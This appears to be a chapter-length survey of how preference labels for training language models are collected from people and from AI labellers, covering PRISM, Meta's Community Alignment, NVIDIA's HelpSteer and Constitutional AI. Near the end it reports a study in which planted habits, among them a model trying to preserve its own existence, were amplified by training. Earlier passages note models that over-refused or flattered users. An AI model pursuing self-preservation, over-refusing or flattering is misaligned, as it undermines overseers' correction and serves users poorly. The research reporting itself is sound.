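For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, chat with 21 language models and rate the replies. They recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and paid £9 an hour. For the UK and the US, they matched participants to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar share. The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

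Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. They then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted each rating to a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. The researchers deliberately did not define a good reply, whereas the contractors for InstructGPT worked from detailed instructions.

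Participants rated 68,371 replies. The task took 70 minutes on average, so pay came to roughly £15,750, or 23p per rating. The researchers had told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which reduced the reading and limited the effect of length on the ratings.

Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into head-to-head results and ranked the models. The order depended on whose ratings they counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank when they counted only US participants. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The order also depended on the topic. An open model called Zephyr did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Even random groups of 100 people disagreed about the order of the top ten, so some of the regional differences may be due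 to chance.

PRISM's ranking also differed from Arena's, with OpenAI's GPT models doing significantly worse and open models such as Zephyr doing significantly better. One likely reason is that Arena's visitors bring more coding and practical tasks. Participants in PRISM also marked down replies that refused a request and, less severely, replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

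Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew small panels, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how the wider population had rated that model. Panels of 10 picked a poorly liked model more often than panels of 100. In the US, panels of 100 men served the population worse than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to serve the population as a whole better than representative ones, but they left non-white participants worse off.

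No model was the first choice more than half the time. The most popular model in the US was a participant's first choice 45% of the time when shown alongside three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected if all the models were equally liked.

### Why replies from one model are too alike

Recruiting varied people achieves little if the replies they compare all express the same outlook. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, annotators cannot record a preference for the religious one, however many are recruited.

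To measure the gap, the Meta team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot prompts in their own language and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies, one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

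Most of the prompts measured participants on two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. On the first scale, a participant scored 1 for choosing a secular reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, and the researchers averaged the scores over the prompts. They scored the second scale the same way. In every country most people were near the middle of both scales, but substantial numbers fell in each of the four corners formed by combining them.

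The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and had a judge based on GPT-4o place the replies on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

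Preference datasets usually show annotators at most four replies. When the researchers drew four from a model in the ordinary way, the set included a reply expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When the set lacked the kind of reply an annotator wanted, they had to choose on other grounds, such as wording or length. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, mostly gives the same outlook in different words, and it did not reliably widen the range of values.

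The team addresses this with negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask the model for all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes each reply with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The instruction doesn't mention religion or security, but the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

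To test whether this helps training, the researchers compared three sets of replies to PRISM's opening prompts: ordinary replies from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies from the same Llama model when asked for variety. The GPT-4o judge labelled which reply was closer to a chosen value, and the researchers fine-tuned models on those labels. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat their untuned versions at expressing that value barely more often than chance. Models trained on the varied replies from the single Llama model won around 70% to 90% of the time.

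The same judge gave the labels and scored the results, and on a hand-labelled test it was right 86% of the time for one scale and 78% for the other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues reasonably argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, because the judge was the same for all three versions. The experiment shows that a model can learn a value once the labels express it, but it doesn't measure whether people who hold that value are happier with the result.

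The method also conflicts somewhat with the advice to collect on-policy labels. When asked for variety, a model writes some replies it would otherwise rarely give, so some labels go to outputs that ordinary users would seldom see. But a developer who wants the model to give such replies more often needs those labels.

### What Meta's money bought

The team used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. They hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each choice took three minutes, as in the earlier illustrative budget, it would have cost between $1.40 and $4.50, and the whole dataset would have cost between about $330,000 and $1 million. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three varied replies and one default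 reply from Llama.

Annotators went through training and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which is enough data to study one person's tastes. Annotators explained 44% of their choices, and 66% of all choices concern text in languages other than English.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment. NVIDIA had already collected three to five judgements on each pair, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues call theirs the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt. Meta used more people per prompt, enough to show how opinion divides. Its researchers marked out a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They avoid calling it representative because they didn't match it by education or region as they had in the survey.

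### NVIDIA's smaller, heavily checked datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are meant for training reward models that predict which reply is more helpful. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the labelling company Scale AI had three to five annotators independently judge each pair of replies. They rated one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other and explained why. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences.

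To filter the answers, the team converted each one to a number from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. It dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team would drop that pair. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The team removed another 22% because their average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

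The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after the first round of filtering and 0.878 after the second. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing answers that disagree raises agreement.

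Even so, these few labels trained a strong reward model. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two replies, and led more than 140 others in October 2024. In earlier tests by the same group, reward models trained on Open-Assistant's data or on Anthropic's published comparisons scored no higher than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings of the replies that these labels cover scored above 80%. Better checking is a plausible cause, but the older datasets also compared replies from weaker models or, in Open-Assistant's case, from people.

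The team also found a use for strength of preference, which Meta had dropped for Llama 3. If m is 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better or much better, the new loss is

loss = −m × ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. This weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Putting the preference strength, m, inside the formula, as Meta did for Llama 2, left the score at 91.5%. Meta's version requires the gap between the two responses' scores to grow with m, while the new one only makes the model learn more from clear preferences.

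*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to 40,476 pairs, with replies from 17 models to prompts written by real users. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. The researchers required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. Agreement after filtering was 0.890.

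| Dataset | People | Judged items | How the makers chose people | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 rated replies | Census match in the UK and US, quotas elsewhere | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 choices among four replies | Five countries, with a balanced subset | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Not given | 7,118 pairs | Scale AI's annotators | 3 to 5 |
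| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs | Degrees, work experience, languages | 3 to 5 |

By 2025 the NVIDIA team considered RewardBench obsolete. The best models scored over 95%, and some questions had formatting that revealed the answer or used GPT-4's opinion as the correct answer. On two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, reward models trained on the new data scored 82.4% and 73.7%, up from previous bests of 70.1% and 64.3%.

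More labels did not always help. The 82.4% came from training on the multilingual pairs alone, a fifth of the data, while training on everything gave 78.5%. Reply length explains part of the difference. When a correct short reply was paired with a flawed short one, the English and multilingual reward models both picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the flawed reply was long, the multilingual model's rate fell to 78% and the English model's to 60%.

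Labels also reflect the instructions given to annotators. NVIDIA told annotators of code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these labels scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts.

The researchers then used the English reward model to steer Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 when they used the multilingual reward model. A language model judges this test, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so the English reward model's tendency to reward length may account for some of its lead. The result also complicates the case for on-policy labels, because Llama improved substantially even though none of the 17 models that wrote the labelled replies was a Llama. Labels on Llama's own replies might have done better.

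### Is disagreement noise or information?

NVIDIA's filter treats disagreement as a sign of a bad label or a bad question. This is reasonable because annotators rush, misread instructions and click the wrong button, and a reward model can memorise their mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public comparisons are noisy. But the same paper notes that people disagree more over complex or ambiguous prompts, and a dissenting label on such a prompt isn't necessarily a mistake.

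In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at what the disagreements were about. Zhilin Wang is also the first author of both HelpSteer papers. They obtained the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged every MultiPref pair. After setting aside cases where everyone was close to indifferent, the researchers found real splits in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

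The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Reply length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word reply or a 53-word reply was better. About a fifth of the disagreements came from prompts with more than one reasonable reading. Mistakes in the replies, which some annotators miss or forgive, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These shares are rough, because researchers who sorted the same cases agreed only moderately with one another.

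Averaging hides such splits. If half of the annotators rate a reply 5 out of 5 and the other half rate it 1, its average is 3, the same as for a reply everyone finds mediocre. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored one reply in a divisive pair above the other by about as wide a margin as in pairs where annotators agreed on the winner.

Their alternative is a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each reply. They tested it on one pair of replies that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on, checking which pair it ranked as more divisive. Ordinary reward models trained on the same labels were right 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new model was right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is still poor, but it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models.

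Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, report a larger benefit. They paid 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate replies on gender-related topics, and people who rated the same reply differed 85% of the time. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Some of that gain may come from having more examples, because the full set held 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies and a majority vote leaves at most one label per reply.

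Demographic groups are also a crude guide to opinion. Agreement over toxicity was low even among women, among men, among liberals and among conservatives. Hiring experts does not remove disagreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) finds that experts judging chatbots' answers on mental health differed because of their professional frameworks, not their demographics. NVIDIA's annotators skipped all requests for medical, legal and financial advice, so the high agreement in its data is weak evidence of agreement on those subjects.

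*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Two datasets give this some support. About 26% of the judgements in MultiPref, which allowed ties, were ties. HelpSteer2-Preference forbade ties, but the average preference was still zero for 22% of its pairs. Forcing a choice may make annotators look more closely, as NVIDIA hoped, or it may turn indifference into what looks like disagreement.

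Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take a stronger position in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that developers should keep disagreement in preference datasets even when it doesn't improve the model, because preserving the variety of human values is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Where a system must give one answer, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and record the dissents. They accept that this costs more. Ziems and colleagues add that the client who commissions the data or the manager who runs the project often decides which values count, rather than the annotators.

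How to treat disagreement between annotators depends on the question. If they disagree about whether a program runs, most of the disagreement is error, and discarding it makes sense. If they disagree about how long an answer should be or whether it should mention God, the average may match nobody's preference. A filter like NVIDIA's removes both kinds of disagreement. Publishing each person's answer lets later users decide what to discard. It adds almost nothing to the cost of collecting several opinions on each pair, so NVIDIA has since added the individual judgements to HelpSteer2.

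### How much of this is open

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and collection methods. He names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for models. Community Alignment is larger, but Meta released it for research, not as the data behind a finished chatbot. PRISM was also released for research.

NVIDIA comes closer to being an exception. It published its labels, its instructions to annotators, a reward model and a chat model steered with that reward model. The data's licence allows commercial use. But the chat model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already steered with preference labels it keeps private. Open-Assistant's work was open at every stage, but its labels compared replies written by volunteers instead of a model. None of these releases is a counterexample to Lambert's claim.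 Lambert's text dates from August 2026 at the latest, so a release later that year could have changed the position.

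## Letting AI models give the labels

PRISM, Meta and NVIDIA all paid people to read and judge replies. A language model can read and judge a reply in seconds. Since 2022, developers have also trained models on AI feedback, meaning preference labels from a model instead of a person. These labels cost far less, but their quality is limited by the model that gives them.

### How a model labels a pair

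Anthropic had been collecting separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the harmlessness labels had taught its models to refuse or give stock advice. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness and took every harmlessness label from a model.

The method starts with rewriting. A model trained only to be helpful gets a request meant to provoke harm, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and its first answer recommends an app for the job. The researchers prompt it to point out what is harmful in that answer and then to rewrite it. They repeat this up to four times per request and fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The labelling then goes as follows:

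1. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful request.
2. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one written principle and the two replies, marked A and B. The text stops just where the answer should come.
3. Software reads the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, and scales them to add up to 100%.
4. A reward model trains on these percentages, mixed with the human labels on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning follows as usual.

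The team wrote 16 principles, which it called a constitution, and the software drew one at random for each pair of replies. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team trained the reward model on 182,831 comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 labelled by people.

A percentage tells the reward model more than a bare choice does. Suppose the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. Scaled, that makes 75% and 25%, and the loss for the pair is

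loss = −0.75 × ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.25 × ln σ(r(B) − r(A)).

The loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.75, which puts the two scores ln 3, or about 1.1, apart. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. Bai and colleagues got much better results from percentages, probably because the feedback model's percentages roughly matched how often it was right. They also had the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, but the reasoning usually ended by naming one reply, which pushed the percentages close to 0 or 100. This made the trained model's replies more extreme, so the team restricted the percentages to between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to about 0.4.

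Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new models almost never dodged a question. The test favoured the new method, though, because the team told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over plain refusals, an instruction the original labellers had not been given. Fresh human labels under the new instruction might have worked as well, but collecting them would have taken another round of paid work, while editing a principle takes a few minutes.

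AI feedback did not prevent over-optimisation. Models trained for too long answered most harmful requests with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The sixteen short principles also hold very little information, so each one matters a great deal. Bai and colleagues admit they picked them in an ad hoc way and think a wider group of people should revise them.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

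In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared AI labels with human ones. They took pairs that people had already judged, from OpenAI's summarisation project and Anthropic's public comparisons, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to steer a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and asked people to judge the outputs.

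| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness is statistically significant. When people compared the two steered models, they chose summaries from the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. These comparisons are stronger evidence than any agreement rate, because people judged the finished models. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

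Models used as labellers favour outputs because of their position in the list. Lee and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order swapped. PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56%. Averaging the two answers reduces this bias but requires the model to process each pair twice.

An AI label cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. The AI figure covers processing an 830-token prompt twice and generating a short explanation, at GPT-4's September 2023 prices. The human figure applies Google's annotation rate, about 11 cents per 50 words, to a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. It excludes annotator training and any extra pay for experts. At $0.06 each, AI labels for 50,000 pairs of this length would cost $3,000. Chatbot replies are longer and would cost more to label.

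Low prices also help with stale labels, because a model can grade outputs as training produces them. One variant of the method did this on a scale of 1 to 10, without a reward model. Each grade was an average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, so equal chances of 7 and 8 gave 7.5. People preferred the summaries from this method to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for training with a reward model built on labels from the same small model. The grader still has blind spots, and training can exploit them as it exploits a reward model's.

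### A public dataset without annotators

Research groups with little money had the most to gain from cheap labels. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, reply to each. GPT-4 read the four replies together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a written description of what each score meant and asked for reasons. This produced over a million scores and 340,025 comparisons, about 19 times as many comparisons as they counted in Open-Assistant's first dataset.

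Many open projects trained models on this data instead of collecting human labels. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, the open model that did well in PRISM's controversial conversations.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices correctly 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets with human labels. Adding human labels from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%. On the fourth, which supplied no training labels, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model seems to have learned what those annotators liked from the added labels, and little that applied to others.

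GPT-4 also judged the chatbot that the researchers steered with this reward model, so the chatbot could have scored higher by matching GPT-4's quirks. Cui and colleagues therefore had people judge 266 of the same pairs. On average, GPT-4 picked their models as the winner 67% of the time, and people did so 64% of the time. But on one set of questions the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 46% for people, and on another they were 57% and 68%. Each of these figures is based on fewer than 100 pairs, so chance plays a part. An expert also worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions, and the wins and losses based on those answers were closer to the annotators' votes than to GPT-4's.

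### What agreement proves

The usual defence of AI labels is that models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The best recent evidence comes from *TaP*, in which Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese dataset of 261,874 comparisons with almost no human work. They had models write prompts for each of 724 university subjects, gathered replies from 65 models and kept five dissimilar replies per prompt. GPT-4 then compared the replies in pairs. To check the labels, three doctoral students and six models judged the same 300 pairs.

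| Study | People with each other | Models with people | Models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | 73–77%, from OpenAI's earlier study | 78% | Not reported |
| Cui and colleagues | 55–58% | 59–61% | Not reported |
| Jin and colleagues | 77–80% | 74–90% | 90–96% |

The rows are not comparable. Cui and colleagues and Jin and colleagues allowed ties, which lowers agreement. Lee and colleagues counted only pairs the original annotator was highly confident about, so 78% probably overstates how well PaLM 2 L would do on ordinary pairs. The 300 pairs in the Chinese study came from models of very different strength, so many were probably easy to judge. Chance alone can also move a rate measured on 300 pairs by four or five percentage points.

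The last column suggests that the models share some mistakes or tastes. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and people and models all make mistakes independently. People in the Chinese study agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, so each would be right about 88% of the time. Models agreed with those people 83% of the time, so they would be right about 94% of the time, and two such models should agree with each other in 88% of cases. They actually agreed in 93%. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, but if the models do share mistakes or tastes, asking five more of them adds much less information than five independent opinions would.

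A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other by ignoring minority preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A labeller that always chooses A agrees with a random person 70% of the time, so it looks more reliable than a human annotator, but it never records the minority's view. GPT-4's results fit this pattern. It agreed with individual annotators 60% of the time and with the majority of the three 69% of the time.

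When many groups train on the same GPT-4 scores, their models all move towards what GPT-4 scored highly. Meta's survey for Community Alignment found that models already cluster in a narrow part of the range of values, and labels from a similar model do nothing to move them out of it. Cui and colleagues warn that AI labellers can also favour certain lengths and styles.

Agreement with people also doesn't predict very well how useful the labels are in training. In the Google study, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices of summaries 79% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74%, yet the two steered models performed equally well. Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of prompting the labeller. The better prompt raised its agreement with people from 76% to 78%, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the other prompt 59% of the time,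 even though the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate.

### Small labellers, and habits that training amplifies

A labeller doesn't have to be a large model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* describes an experiment with models of 125 million and 500 million parameters. The researchers trained the small model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the remaining pairs. They then trained a larger model on those labels, giving each pair a weight of

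2 × (σ(gap) − 0.5),

where the gap is the difference between the small model's scores for the two replies. A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.24, so doubtful pairs count for little. The larger model did better than one trained on human labels throughout, and this still held when the small model learned from only 20% of them.

The labels on Anthropic's public comparisons are noisy, and the small model may just have filtered out the noise. Success was also measured by a reward model's score rather than by people, and each result comes from a single run. If the results hold up, the method would cut the need for human labels to a fifth, which is still 34,000 judgements on the Anthropic data.

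A more worrying problem is that a comparison records which reply won but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose poor answers did not. They then trained it on GPT-4.1's rankings of its replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of replies containing the word rose from 19% to 100% with both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation.

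When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The habit of using the word still spread because the better replies tended to contain it. In 41% of the training pairs, the winner contained the word and the loser did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Selecting the best of 16 replies also strengthened nine other planted habits, including promoting Coca-Cola, claiming that one sex is superior and trying to preserve the model's own existence.

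The researchers deliberately created this link between habit and quality, and the amplification disappeared when they removed it. How often such links arise by accident is unknown. Human labels would not have prevented the problem either, because people who judged the same kind of pairs also mostly chose the replies with the word. But a pipeline without human readers loses the chance that someone reading thousands of replies may notice that they all mention AI and report it, as annotators with a shared chat room could do in the early OpenAI projects. Hahm and colleagues found no existing method that fully fixed the problem without making the replies worse.

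### What people are still paid for

Companies with leading models still hire people to read their output. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Leaked documents showed that the contractors were steering ChatGPT away from flattery and from talking as if it were human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

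Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds, from the same report, that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and whether it overuses emojis, patronising phrases or "AI-speak". For example, "I found some information" is acceptable, but "as a chef, I like to" is not. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. One reviewer described the work as "very rote" and the instructions as changing and often contradictory. The pay was over $50 an hour, more than three times the median in the 2025 survey of American data workers. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the company Mercor organises the work through a recruiting firm.

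This labour creates a privacy risk that AI labels could partly avoid. OpenAI removes usernames and tries to remove personal details, but it admits that some get through. The reviewer who spoke to Cox doubted that users know anyone reads their chats. Sharing is on by default for ordinary accounts, but users can opt out in ChatGPT's settings.

Experts earn more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates reaching $150 an hour or more for lawyers, programmers, investment bankers and journalists, who find work through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. It describes the work as precarious despite the pay. At $150 an hour, a three-minute judgement costs $7.50, as much as 125 AI labels at the 2023 price.

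Experts can apply their judgment to more replies by writing down how they judge. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for good replies to 5,000 conversations, and a model checks each new reply against them. A written criterion applies to any reply to the same request, including replies from future models, so it stays useful much longer than a preference label, which covers only the two outputs compared. This method relies on the checking model interpreting the criteria correctly.

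People therefore have to check the AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor the quality of AI labels, and points to recent methods for combining many biased AI labels with a few careful human ones. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Jin and colleagues had people judge 300 pairs to test a method that labelled over 260,000.

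### Where the shortage is now

For summaries and everyday conversation, the number of labels is no longer the main limit. A small group can buy tens of thousands of AI labels for a few thousand dollars, and the Google results suggest these labels train a model about as well as human labels do. The evidence is weaker for subjects where the labelling model makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues advise treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, and the pay Bianet reports suggests companies value their skill.

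Project Lily doesn't fit a simple shift from quantity to skill. Its contractors judge tone, which most fluent readers can do, and OpenAI employs hundreds of them. One likely reason is that models are poor judges of faults they share. A model that flatters users or writes in "AI-speak" may not mark other models down for it. If so, some ordinary human judgement will still be needed however good the labelling models get at harder tasks.

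Better labelling models don't solve the separate problem of representativeness. A model can apply whatever values its instructions specify, but somebody first has to find out what different people want. Paying lawyers and bankers more for labels doesn't help with that, and asking a varied crowd can be much cheaper, as PRISM showed.

Checking labels with experts is also affordable on a small scale. If three specialists each spent three minutes on each of 300 pairs, as many as the doctoral students judged, the work would take 45 hours in total and cost $6,750 at $150 an hour. A small research group may find it harder to recruit three suitable specialists than to pay them.
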